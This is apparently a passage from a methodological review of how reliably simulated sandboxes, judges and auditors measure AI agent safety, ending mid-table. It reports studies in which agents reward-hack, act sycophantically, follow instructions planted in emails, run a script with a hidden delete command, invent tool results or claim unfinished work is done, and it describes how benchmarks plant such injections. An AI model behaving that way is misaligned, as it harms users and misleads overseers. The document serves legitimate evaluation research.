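Each alternative simulator, prompt or judge should be one the evaluator would have been willing to use. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners, explains that the aim is to learn how far a score generalizes to other conditions that the researcher considers equally acceptable. Switching to an emulator that loses track of which files exist would probably change the failure rate, but the change would reveal little about the original emulator.

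### Repeated runs

Before testing the effect of a new simulator, prompt or judge, an evaluator needs to know how much results vary when the setup stays the same. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of software problems. An agent's success rate on a single pass through the problems varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the pass. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the least random setting. If a new emulator moves a score by two points, the difference could easily be chance.

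*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool that generates many scenarios about one behaviour and measures how often it occurs. The researchers ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scores changed little between runs of scenarios that almost always or almost never produced the behaviour. They changed most in the scenarios in between, where a small difference in the conversation could change the result.

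*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found that 99.8% of repeated requests to judges at first returned a stored copy of the earlier answer, because the service relaying the requests was saving responses. An evaluator who missed this would conclude that the judges were perfectly consistent.

Repeating one scenario also adds little evidence about deployment. If the storage agent deletes the finance backup in 300 of 1,000 runs, the evaluator has a good estimate of how often it fails in that situation, but still knows about only one situation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring this with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than from inconsistency on the same task. With *S* scenarios and *R* runs of each, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative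 is

*n* = *SR* / (1 + (*R* − 1) × ICC).

With an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.5, running ten scenarios 100 times each gives about as much information as 20 runs that each use a different scenario. If the agent fails in 20% of the 1,000 runs, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. Treating the runs as independent would put it at 2.5. Running each scenario another 900 times would barely reduce the margin. Spreading the original 1,000 runs over 100 scenarios would give as much information as about 182 independent runs, although the new scenarios would still have to resemble deployment.

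### Changing one part at a time

Suppose an evaluator has two emulators and two judges for the storage sandbox, and the four combinations give these failure rates:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emulator A | 10% | 14% |
| Emulator B | 12% | 30% |

With emulator A and judge 1 as the baseline, changing only the emulator raises the rate by 2 points, and changing only the judge raises it by 4. Adding these effects predicts 16% for emulator B with judge 2, but the actual rate is 30%. The 14-point difference is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, emulator B's output might include side effects that emulator A's leaves out, such as pictures vanishing from a client's website. If judge 1 ignores side effects and judge 2 counts them, neither change makes much difference without the other.

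The effects of changing the judge and changing the simulators can also cancel out. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes a shopping and payments test that measures task completion, not safety. Language models simulate both the users and the tools. With GPT-5 as simulator and judge, an agent running on GPT-5 completed 85.8% of its tasks. Replacing the judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered this to 75.8%, and replacing the simulators as well raised it to 86.6%. Comparing only the first and last figures would hide two changes of about ten points each. The five agents tested ranked in the same order in all three setups. The researchers did not run the fourth combination, Gemini simulators with a GPT-5 judge, so we can't tell from their results whether the two changes interact.

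### Factorial designs

A factorial design avoids this problem by running every combination. The result of batch *k* with emulator *e* and judge *j* is then

*y*ₑⱼₖ = *μ* + *α*ₑ + *β*ⱼ + (*αβ*)ₑⱼ + *ε*ₑⱼₖ,

where *μ* is the overall average, *α* the effect of the emulator, *β* the effect of the judge, *αβ* their interaction and *ε* random variation between batches. In the example, *μ* is 16.5%. Emulator B adds 4.5 points to this average, judge 2 adds 5.5, and their interaction adds 3.5, which gives 30%. (The interaction is smaller here than the 14 points above because the formula measures every effect from the average of all four cells, not from the first one.)

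Each effect's share of the variance among the four rates is proportional to the effect squared. The squares are 20.25 for the emulator, 30.25 for the judge and 12.25 for the interaction, or about 32%, 48% and 20% of the total. The evaluator should therefore look at the judge first. These shares apply only to the emulators and judges in the experiment, and a worse judge would have raised the judge's share.

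The evaluator also needs enough runs to tell an interaction from chance. The 14-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points with 100 independent runs in each cell, and about 7 points with 400. Testing two versions of all seven parts in the first table would take 128 combinations. The evaluator could use a fractional design, which tests a balanced selection of them, but then couldn't tell some interactions apart.

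Full factorial experiments on agents are feasible. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) varied five settings of an agent that does scientific work, including its instructions, time limit and underlying model. They ran all 432 combinations five times on each of four tasks. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished in some of the five runs but not in others. Extra time helped only if the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it, so an experiment that varied only the time limit might or might not have found a benefit, depending on the other settings. These tasks tested skill, but a safety score could depend on the agent's software in the same way.

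### What more scenarios can't fix

When the aim is to compare agents, the interactions that matter most are those between an agent and a part of the sandbox. A judge that is equally strict with every agent shifts all the failure rates together, but one that is lenient with a particular agent's style can change the ranking. Anand gives the error variance of an agent's average score, relative to other agents, as

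*V*ₐₛ/*n*ₛ + *V*ₐⱼ/*n*ⱼ + *V*ₐₛⱼ/(*n*ₛ*n*ⱼ) + *V*ᵣ/(*n*ₛ*n*ⱼ*n*ᵣ),

for *n*ₛ scenarios, *n*ⱼ judges and *n*ᵣ repeats. *V*ₐₛ is the variance that arises because some scenarios are harder for one agent than for another, *V*ₐⱼ arises because judges treat agents differently, *V*ₐₛⱼ comes from the three-way interaction, and *V*ᵣ is random variation. Adding scenarios shrinks every term except *V*ₐⱼ/*n*ⱼ, which only more judges can reduce. If a judge's leniency towards particular agents has a standard deviation of 2 points, two equally safe agents could easily differ by 5 points after a million runs.

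Anand estimated these variances from 350,000 judgments of chatbot answers. Reliability here is the share of variance in average scores that reflects real differences between systems, and 0.8 is a common target. On the benchmark MT-Bench, the estimate from six current models was that reliability with a single judge could not exceed 0.798, however many questions it scored. With three more judges, one deliberately weak, the limit fell to 0.600. When judges compared two answers instead of scoring each on a scale, the limit rose to 0.986, so changing the judge's task can help more than adding questions. The same algebra applies to emulators. If an emulator's quirks give one agent an advantage, running more scenarios through it won't remove that advantage.

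### Swapping simulated users and tools

Few developers of safety tests report this kind of analysis. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 agent-safety benchmarks and found none designed mainly to test robustness, such as whether an agent behaves the same way when a request is reworded. A few reported how much results varied between runs. Such reporting is rare elsewhere too. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, at most a fifth stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once.

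Researchers have swapped the simulated user more often than any other part, usually in tests of skill. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) gave the same GPT-5.5 agent seven different simulated users on 375 customer-service tasks. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, and from 58.8% to 88.6% on the retail tasks alone. Each user did each task only once, so part of the spread is chance. Seshadri and colleagues found a difference of nearly 9 points between two versions of Claude Sonnet playing the customer.

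Other tests were less sensitive. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of long business tasks, success ranged only from 30.7% to 36.0% across simulated users. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), one agent scored 39.2 when GPT-4.1 simulated the user and 44.5 when GPT-5 did. Sensitivity therefore has to be measured separately for each sandbox.

A simulator can change what a test measures without changing the score much. Jain and Sandhu found that simulated users often gave information before the agent asked for it, contrary to their instructions. This had little average effect on success, but in successful runs the agent made about one fewer tool call. The same behavior could undermine a safety test. If a simulated office manager volunteers that a finance backup is the only copy, the test no longer measures whether the agent would think to ask.

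Changing the model that simulates the user can also change how much agents' scores differ. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tested four assistants that offer help without waiting for a request. Their success rates ranged from 13% to 26% when Claude 4.5 Sonnet played the user, and from 11% to 44% when a small Qwen model did.

*TACT-Bench* (2026), a safety test, swapped the model playing a manipulative user. The agents' average failure rate fell by about 3.4 points, and their ranking stayed the same. But the two simulated users led to the same outcome on only 77–85% of individual tasks, so many changes must have cancelled out in the average. Some of those changes would probably have occurred in a second run with the same simulated user.

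Gupta and colleagues ran the closest safety experiment to an emulator swap, although the model they replaced writes the user's messages as well as the tool replies. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote one set of scenarios, and four models ran them. The agents were Claude models with and without instructions to show an odd trait, so the test should have told the two versions apart. For one trait, growing more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, the versions differed by only about 1 point on a ten-point scale when GPT-5 ran the scenarios, and by about 6 when the other models did. An evaluator who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the trait was barely present.

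Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the ranking of four Claude models, by how much each favoured itself when acting as a neutral judge, survived changes to the test. They used Kendall's *W*, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical:

*W* = 12*D* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)).

Here *m* is the number of rankings and *n* the number of models. To get *D*, the evaluator adds up each model's ranks, subtracts the average total from each sum, and adds up the squares of these differences. *W* was 0.66 when the researchers varied the number of example transcripts and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, but only 0.38 when they varied how much the testing model reasoned. Four random rankings would give a *W* of 0.25 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly every version, so that finding is much firmer than the order of the other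 three.

### Swapping the auditor

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, ran Petri coding audits as a factorial experiment, crossing four pairs of auditor and agent with three kinds of preparation for the auditor: no extra material, a real codebase to draw on, or transcripts of the agent on a related benchmark. Each combination had about 20 runs, and three judge models scored every run from 1 to 10. The table gives the average scores for reward hacking.

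| Auditor | Agent | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5 could look almost free of reward hacking or extremely prone to it, depending on which model was the auditor and what materials that auditor had. The codebase lowered the scores a lot when Grok was the auditor. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor, it hardly lowered them because they were already near the bottom of the scale.

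The effect of the materials differed significantly between pairs for all three behaviours in the study. One was sycophancy, defined here as supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user. With GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor and no extra material, DeepSeek looked more sycophantic, scoring 5.7 to Grok's 3.4. With the codebase, DeepSeek scored 4.1 and Grok 5.0. The second gap could be chance, but someone who saw only the audits with the codebase would have no reason to think DeepSeek was the more sycophantic model.

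The wording of the scenario also mattered. The transcripts came with a summary of the benchmark, and the summary alone produced most of the rise in reward hacking. When Slater and colleagues used Kissane and colleagues' five reward-hacking scenarios instead, the transcripts no longer raised the scores, but a library of codebases still lowered them for three of the four pairs. When they rescored the same runs with Kissane and colleagues' yes-or-no question instead of the ten-point scale, neither effect was statistically significant. They advise trying several auditors before starting a study like this.

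Kissane and colleagues varied the auditor, agent, discriminator and relevance of the materials in their coding audits, mostly one at a time. Real materials made the audits more realistic with both a weaker auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, and the stronger one's audits were more realistic throughout. But nearly all of these checks measured the realism win rate, so they show that the gain in realism doesn't depend on one auditor but leave open whether the rate of reward hacking does.

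### Agreement between safety benchmarks

Evaluators can also compare a sandbox with other tests. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm gives agents openly harmful tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent plant malicious instructions in material the agent reads, and ODCV-Bench pressures agents to break rules to meet performance targets. The benchmarks' rankings of the 11 models with complete results barely agreed, with a Kendall's *W* of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Random rankings would agree at least that well 94% of the time.

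Grok 4.20 had the highest unsafe rate on AgentHarm (74%) and ODCV-Bench (67%), but the lowest on AgentDojo (40%). Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate on ODCV-Bench (12%) but 100% on AgentDojo. The strongest correlation between any two benchmarks was −0.53, between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, and it was not significant after correction for six comparisons.

This is good evidence against judging an agent's overall safety from one benchmark, but weak evidence about simulators, because the benchmarks test different risks. An agent that refuses to help criminals may still obey an instruction hidden in an email. Within AgentDojo, which uses the same method in every setting, rankings from four of the five settings correlated at 0.76 to 0.92.

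AgentDojo and InjecAgent test the same risk, but 10 of the 12 models never failed on InjecAgent, so it could hardly rank them. The AgentDojo scores also need checking, because GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed every planted instruction there but none on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues attribute the AgentDojo result to capable agents following all instructions, but such agents would have followed them on InjecAgent too. The paper calculates the AgentDojo score as 1 minus a value called "security". If that value recorded successful attacks, the AgentDojo ranking would be reversed and the correlation of −0.53 would become +0.53.

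### Errors that the models share

Two simulations can agree because they contain a similar error, as Law warns. The risk is greatest when the agent, emulator and judge come from one model family and have learned much the same things. Suppose all three wrongly treat the storage service as having a recycle bin. The agent then deletes the finance backup as if it could be restored, and neither the emulator nor the judge corrects the mistake. Bonagiri and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as both emulator and judge in their ToolEmu experiments, and also tested it as an agent.

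Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. Three judges that each miss 20% of unsafe runs would all miss the same 0.8% of those runs if their errors were independent, but up to 20% if their errors coincided. Anand found that judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, so a panel from one company provides fewer independent judgments than it has judges.

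The few direct checks for favouritism are reassuring. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which introduced ODCV-Bench, normally excludes a judge's verdicts on its own runs. Including them would have changed 6 of 318 labels and no rankings. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* also found no sign that simulated users preferred assistants running on the same model. However, a judge that is impartial between agents can still make factual errors about the environment, such as basing a verdict on a recycle bin that doesn't exist.

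If the storage agent's failure rate stays near 10% with emulators and judges from several companies, the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. A ranking of agents that stays the same under those changes supports choosing the safer agent better than a single set of scores does. Neither result shows that the rate would be 10% with real tools. Models from different companies were trained on many of the same descriptions of storage services, so they may all simulate the same nonexistent recycle bin. The evaluator has to run the deletion on working software to find that error.

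## Running the same tasks with simulated and real tools

The most direct way to find such errors, short of deployment, is to run the same agent on the same scenario with emulated tools and in an executable environment, then compare the results.

The simulated and real versions of a task have to start from the same files, so the evaluator has to fill a real disk first and then describe its contents to the emulator. Otherwise, different results could come from the files rather than the tools. Balci describes this as the double validation problem.

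### Runs, rates and rankings

A simulated sandbox can agree with an executable environment about which agent is safest, about how often an agent fails, or about what happens on a particular task. Suppose an evaluator tests three storage agents on the same 1,000 tasks in both settings and gets these failure rates:

| Agent | Emulated tools | Executable environment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1% |
| B | 20% | 2% |
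| C | 40% | 4% |

A is the safest agent in both columns, but someone using the simulated rates to predict how often customers will lose files would be wrong by a factor of ten. The correlation between the columns is still 1, because correlation measures whether figures rise and fall together, not whether they are equal.

Equal failure rates don't guarantee that the same tasks fail. If an agent fails 10 of 100 tasks in both settings, they could be the same 10 tasks or 10 completely different ones. In the second case, the two settings would still agree on 80 tasks, but the simulated failures wouldn't help identify which real tasks are dangerous.

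Some disagreement between simulated and real results is ordinary variation between runs. An agent with a 10% chance of failing each task would get the same result twice on only 82% of tasks, even with identical tools. An evaluator should therefore run the tasks twice with real tools and use the agreement between those runs as the standard for how closely the simulated results should match the real ones.

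### Replaying simulated actions for real

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, ran the agent in the real environment and in a simulated one, then added a third run that replayed the actions from the simulated run, in order, in the real environment. If a task succeeds in simulation but fails on replay, the simulator accepted something that the real environment does not. The consistency ratio is the success rate on replay divided by the success rate of the original run in the real environment.

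*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) used this method on two text games, ALFWorld (household chores, 100 tasks) and SciWorld (school science experiments, 40 tasks). The "real" environment was the original game software. One simulator was a directly prompted language model, and the other, Trace2Env, is itself an agent. Before the test, a model turns recordings of past games into a reference book of commands, rules and examples. During a run, Trace2Env looks up what it needs in the book, keeps a separate record of the state, and submits each change to software that checks it before storing it.

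| Game | Simulator | Success in the real game | Success in simulation | Success on replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Direct prompting | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld | Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld | Direct prompting | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld | Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

Direct prompting gave a success rate on ALFWorld only four points from the real one, but almost none of its runs worked on replay. In one, the agent used a "put" command that the game doesn't support. The prompted model returned a message that the object was in place, and its later output was consistent with that mistake. Trace2Env correctly returned that nothing had happened, and the agent went on to find the right command, "move". An error like this can spoil most runs, because ALFWorld's chores usually involve putting something somewhere.

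The 3% measures how well the simulator matches the real tools. It doesn't predict how the agent would perform with them, because an agent that saw the real error message would have tried something else, which a replayed sequence can't do. On SciWorld, Trace2Env's advantage on replay is six tasks out of 40, which could be chance.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, compared results task by task. Their main test used WebShop, a mock online shop where the agent has to buy the product a customer describes, and a simulator trained on recordings of the shop. An agent running on the small model Qwen3-8B solved 29 of 200 tasks in the real shop, 33 in the simulated one and 24 on replay. The totals are close, but only 10 of the 24 replayed successes were tasks the agent had solved in the real shop. The pairwise consistency ratio captures this:

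CR_pw = (tasks solved both in the real environment and on replay) / (tasks solved in the real environment),

which is 10/29, or about 0.34, although the ordinary consistency ratio is 0.83. The researchers used the least random setting for the agent, but some of the mismatch may still be variation between runs.

Simulated success rates can also be ten times higher than real ones. In TextWorld, another text game, an agent using the very small model Qwen3-1.7B solved 7 of 200 tasks in the real game and 75 in simulation. The even smaller Qwen3-0.6B solved none in the real game and 85 in simulation, while GPT-5 solved all 200 in both. A simulator that leaves out obstacles makes weak agents look far more capable than they are. The overall ranking still stayed roughly right, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between real and simulated results across all the agents that Huang and colleagues tested.

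Scoring each reply by its similarity to the real one does not reliably catch such problems. Huang and colleagues took real replies and removed either irrelevant items or the one item the agent needed next. A word-overlap score gave 0.96 to the replies without the needed item and only 0.80 to those without the irrelevant ones. They therefore trained a simulator to preserve the agent's next step instead. A fixed reference model calculates *ℓ*, the average log-probability of the recorded next action, once after the real reply and once after the simulated one. The simulator's reward is

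*R* = −|*ℓ*ₛᵢₘ − *ℓ*ᵣₑₐₗ|,

which is highest when the simulated reply makes that action exactly as likely as the real reply does. With this training, Qwen3-0.6B's false successes fell from 85 to 19. Huang and colleagues still recommend replay in the real environment as the definitive check before anyone draws conclusions about deployment.

### When the order changes

*From Word to World* also reports results for seven agents, which show that a simulator can get success rates wrong but rankings right, or the reverse. The simulator was a small open model trained on recordings of GPT-4o using the real environments. The table gives success rates in percent.

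| Agent | WebShop, real | WebShop, simulated | SciWorld, real | SciWorld, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 | 49.0 | 66.0 | 45.6 |
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 33.0 | 68.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 17.4 | 35.0 | 37.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0 | 21.1 | 56.0 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1 | 12.2 | 43.4 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 17.7 | 14.9 | 36.8 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.0 | 4.9 | 12.6 | 12.0 |

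The simulator with the more accurate average ranks the agents less accurately, so it is worse for choosing one. On WebShop, the simulated rates are too low by more than a quarter on average, but the agents' ranking is nearly right, with only two pairs of neighbours swapped. On SciWorld, the average is close (42.1% in simulation and 45.4% in the real game), but GPT-4 Turbo moves from fifth place to second and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from second to fourth.

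The simulator was usually less reliable for weaker agents, which often did things that were rare in the recordings. On WebShop, GPT-4o mini's consistency ratio was 0.16. In a separate experiment on SciWorld, training the simulator on recordings of four agents instead of GPT-4o alone raised GPT-4o mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81. Starting simulated WebShop sessions from real search results also raised GPT-4o's ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1.

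### The same actions, judged with real and simulated replies

A simulated reply can mislead the judge as well as the agent. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on the judge separately in *Gecko*, which simulates tools so that an agent can rehearse a task before using the real ones. They kept the agent's actions the same by using one set of GPT-4o's solutions to multi-step tool tasks. The benchmark's own evaluator labelled each solution a success or a failure. A language-model judge then assessed the solutions twice, once with the real tools' replies and once with Gecko's.

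The judge's true positive rate, the share of successful solutions it recognized, was 96.7% with real tools and 91.3% with simulated tools. Its true negative rate, the share of failed solutions it recognized, was 87.5% with both. The simulated replies therefore made the judge reject a larger share of good solutions, but they did not make it accept a larger share of bad ones. The equal true negative rates do not show whether it missed the same failures both times.

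If an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks, this judge would report a success rate of about 63% with real tools and 60% with simulated ones. The simulated figure matches the true rate only because the judge's extra rejections happen to offset the failures it wrongly counts as successes.

These results are encouraging for evaluators who want to use simulated transcripts, but they cover only part of what happens in a sandbox. The tool calls were fixed, so a false reply could not change what the agent did next, and the ALFWorld runs show how much such changes can matter. In addition, Gecko's judge decided whether a task was complete, not whether anything unsafe had happened.

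### What robotics has learned

Roboticists have long made comparisons of this kind, because physical trials are slow and can break the robot. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, propose using the same framework for language-model agents. For an agent *π*, the sim-to-real gap is

*G*(*π*) = *ψ*ₛ(*π*) − *ψ*ᵣ(*π*),

where *ψ*ₛ and *ψ*ᵣ are the same measure, such as the success rate, in simulation and in reality.

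A simulator ranks two agents correctly if the gap between simulated and real scores is the same for both, because the simulated difference between the agents equals the real difference plus the difference between their gaps. For example, if simulated grippers never drop anything, every robot program will succeed too often, but the best one may still come first. On SciWorld, the gaps were −20.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and +13.2 for GPT-4 Turbo, which was enough to reverse Claude's real lead of 29 points.

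Correlation is the usual summary of how well simulated results track real ones. For the seven agents above it is 0.97 on WebShop and 0.81 on SciWorld, and 0.81 may sound reassuring for a simulator that put GPT-4 Turbo ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developers of SIMPLER, a set of simulated tests for robot arms, therefore also use the mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *v*ᵢⱼ.

Here *v*ᵢⱼ is the real difference in success between agents *i* and *j* if the simulation puts them in the wrong order, and 0 if it doesn't. Ranking errors therefore count for more when the two agents differ more in real success. The result is 2.2 points for WebShop and 14.3 for SciWorld, which makes the problem with SciWorld's simulated rankings much clearer.

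Robotics also offers a way to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones, as in a method called SureSim. In its simplest form, the evaluator runs *n* tasks in both settings, finds the average difference, and adds it to the average from a large number of simulated runs:

*θ* = *s̄* + (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ),

where *s̄* is the simulated failure rate over all tasks, and *r*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are 1 if the agent fails task *i* in the real and the simulated setting, and 0 otherwise. This corrects the rate even when the simulator is biased, but it saves real trials only if the two settings agree on individual tasks. Suppose the storage agent fails 10% of tasks with real tools and 12% with emulated ones, and 9% of tasks fail in both. With 200 paired tasks and unlimited simulated runs, the margin of error is 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.2 from the 200 real runs alone. If the emulated rate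 is 20% and only 8% of tasks fail in both, the margin is 5.0 points, and the evaluator would do better to ignore the simulation.

Liu and colleagues sort the causes of the gap into four groups and find a counterpart of each for language-model agents. Real inputs may be messier, with typing errors or requests in other languages. The agent's possible actions may be harder to tell apart, because real systems contain several similar tools. The real environment may return timeouts or incomplete data. The test may also reward the wrong behavior by ignoring cost or delay. In one study they cite, GPT-5's error rate on tool calls rose from 13.5% for English requests to 28.5% for Chinese ones. Models often chose the right tool but filled in values in the user's language, which the software could not accept but an emulator that understands Chinese might.

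Robotics has not solved the problem either. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI-written programs for robots and other machines. It found that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also passes on the physical machine.

### Unsafe behaviour

Most of this evidence is about whether agents complete tasks, and it may not apply to whether they act safely. An unsafe action can come early in a run, before the simulator has made many errors, so it may be more likely than a complete solution to work when replayed with real tools. But the harm is often a side effect that the emulator leaves out. Misbehaving agents also tend to take unusual actions, which the simulator in *From Word to World* handled worst.

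No published study seems to have run the same safety scenarios with both emulated and real tools. The closest is *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), which compares models with and without tools while keeping the prompts, rules and sampling settings the same. Some models that followed every rule in text alone shifted to high-risk behaviour once they could act. The tools were part of a constrained simulation of a single domain, so the study measures the effect of having tools but not the effect of those tools being real. Its method would still suit a comparison of real and emulated tools, because it separately scores what an agent says, what it attempts and what effect it has. The storage agent, for example, might attempt the same deletions with both kinds of tools but cause different damage.

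In their survey of safety benchmarks, Li and colleagues argue that simulation makes agents look safer than they are. They contrast ToolEmu's failure rate of 23.9% with unsafe rates of 50–86% on seemingly benign requests in *OpenAgentSafety*, which uses real tools. The conclusion may be right, but this comparison can't establish it. The two benchmarks used different tasks, judges and agents, and the agents are about two years apart. The ToolEmu figure is for the safest agent tested, while the *OpenAgentSafety* range covers seven models. *OpenAgentSafety* also excludes runs that ended before the agent reached the hazard, which raises its percentages.

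### What real tools add to a safety test

*OpenAgentSafety*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, runs each of its 356 tasks in a separate container. The agent gets a working command line, file system, Python interpreter and web browser, along with local copies of web applications for sharing files, managing code and tracking issues. In one task, a script the agent is supposed to run contains a hidden command to delete files. Most of the models ran it without checking its contents. Running the script in the container deletes the files, while in a simulated sandbox the damage would depend on whether the emulator worked out what the script does.

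A short program written for each task then inspects the final state of the files, databases and websites, and a language-model judge reads the transcript. Depending on the agent, the judge called between 6% and 15% of tasks safe when the program had found damage. The judge often missed such damage in tasks involving security or passwords. A simulated sandbox has no independent record that would reveal these misses.

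The program can't replace the judge because it doesn't count failed attempts. For GPT-4o, the judge found unsafe behaviour in 65.8% of the runs that reached a hazard, and the program found it in 32.6%. Both figures are incomplete. Two experts who reviewed a sample of about 100 GPT-4o runs labelled 71.7% unsafe, twice the judge's 35.9% for the same runs.

Tests with real tools also show what an agent cannot do. According to the judge, 35–49% of runs ended before the agent reached the hazard, often because it could not log in or navigate a website. The experts' labels suggest that this share is too high, but agents do fail in this way. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unsafely in 49% of the runs that reached a hazard, or about 30% of all its runs. Li and colleagues mention the term "security by incompetence" for agents that look safe because they lack the skill to do damage. An emulator that lets every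 login succeed would hide this protection, which a more capable agent would not have.

Building such tests takes a lot of work, and developers are trying to automate it. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) describes a system that generates a safety goal, a starting state and a program that verifies the outcome for each test. The program must confirm a violation from the actions the agent executed and their observable effects, so planting a malicious instruction where the agent will read it is not enough.

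### Executable environments are artificial too

Defenders of simulated sandboxes can reply that executable environments also differ from the real world. The websites in *OpenAgentSafety* are local copies, and language models play the agent's colleagues and customers. Of its tasks, 80 were written by hand, and GPT-4o produced the rest by varying the social setting. An agent may recognize such a test as easily as a simulated one, since GPT-5.2 also recognized coding benchmarks built from real software projects as tests. An emulator that agrees with a container can replace it, but both may misestimate how often the agent would fail in deployment.

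Executable environments also cover fewer situations. *OpenAgentSafety* says that adding tasks remains difficult because each new kind needs its own working websites or software. Ruan and colleagues put the time per test at about eight hours with real tools and 15 minutes with ToolEmu's emulated ones. At those rates, 400 hours would be enough for about 50 real tests or 1,600 emulated ones. The larger emulated set, though less accurate, could easily reveal a kind of failure that the 50 real tests miss.

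Finding more kinds of failure doesn't make the measured failure rate accurate, so an evaluator can also rebuild some of the simulated scenarios with real software. For example, 200 hours could go to 800 simulated scenarios and another 200 to rebuilding 25 of them. The 25 should be a random sample that includes scenarios where the simulated run was safe. Rebuilding only the failures would show which were false alarms, but not reveal harms that the emulator had left out. With only 25 pairs, the comparison can detect only large errors. If the agent fails in 1% of real runs, for example, 25 runs will probably contain no failures.

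## Forecasting misbehaviour by replaying real deployments

Emulators and containers don't show how often an agent will meet a dangerous situation once people use it. A company that already runs a public model has better evidence in its records of what users asked. Williams and colleagues used such records to forecast how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave, then measured how often it did. Their method, deployment simulation, combines historical data validation with predictive validation. They tested it mainly on ordinary ChatGPT conversations and less completely on coding agents with emulated tools.

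### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose someone asked ChatGPT for help with a household budget and then asked what a loan would cost each month, and GPT-5.2 answered both questions. To forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave, the researchers remove GPT-5.2's answer about the loan and everything after it, then have GPT-5.4 answer instead. The user's messages and the earlier answer are real, so only the last answer is simulated.

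The researchers pick user messages at random from past conversations, so each kind of request appears about as often as it did in those conversations, and nobody has to guess the mix. An automated audit then searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers have not listed. They add anything important to the list, freeze the judge's instructions for every kind, and have the judge label the new answers. The share it flags is the forecast. After the release, the same judge labels answers that GPT-5.4 gave to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

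The replay stops after one answer, so it can't show how the user would have reacted or whether the model would have misbehaved later in the conversation. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The study used 1.3 million conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), dating from August 2025 to March 2026. More than half, about 700,000, are with GPT-5.4. The judge looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine are misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished work that isn't done. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models were already in use, so these forecasts are validation on historical data. They intended the forecast for GPT-5.4 as a real prediction.

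### How large the errors were

Most of these behaviours occur in fewer than 100 of every 100,000 answers, so a forecast can be wrong by a factor of ten and still be off by only a tiny fraction of a percentage point. Williams and colleagues therefore use the symmetric multiplicative error. For a forecast *a* and a real rate *b*, it is

*E* = max(*a*/*b*, *b*/*a*).

The error is the larger of the forecast and real rates divided by the smaller, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1. For self-harm, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 5.5 per 100,000 answers and the real rate was 3.7, an error of 1.5. A forecast of 2.5 would have been too low by the same factor. The ratio becomes infinite if a behaviour never appears in one of the samples, so the researchers calculate the rate for *K* events in *N* answers as (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1). Zero events in 100,000 answers then give a rate of about 0.5 per 100,000.

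The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 answers. The last column shows the error from assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Error of the forecast | Error if assuming no change |
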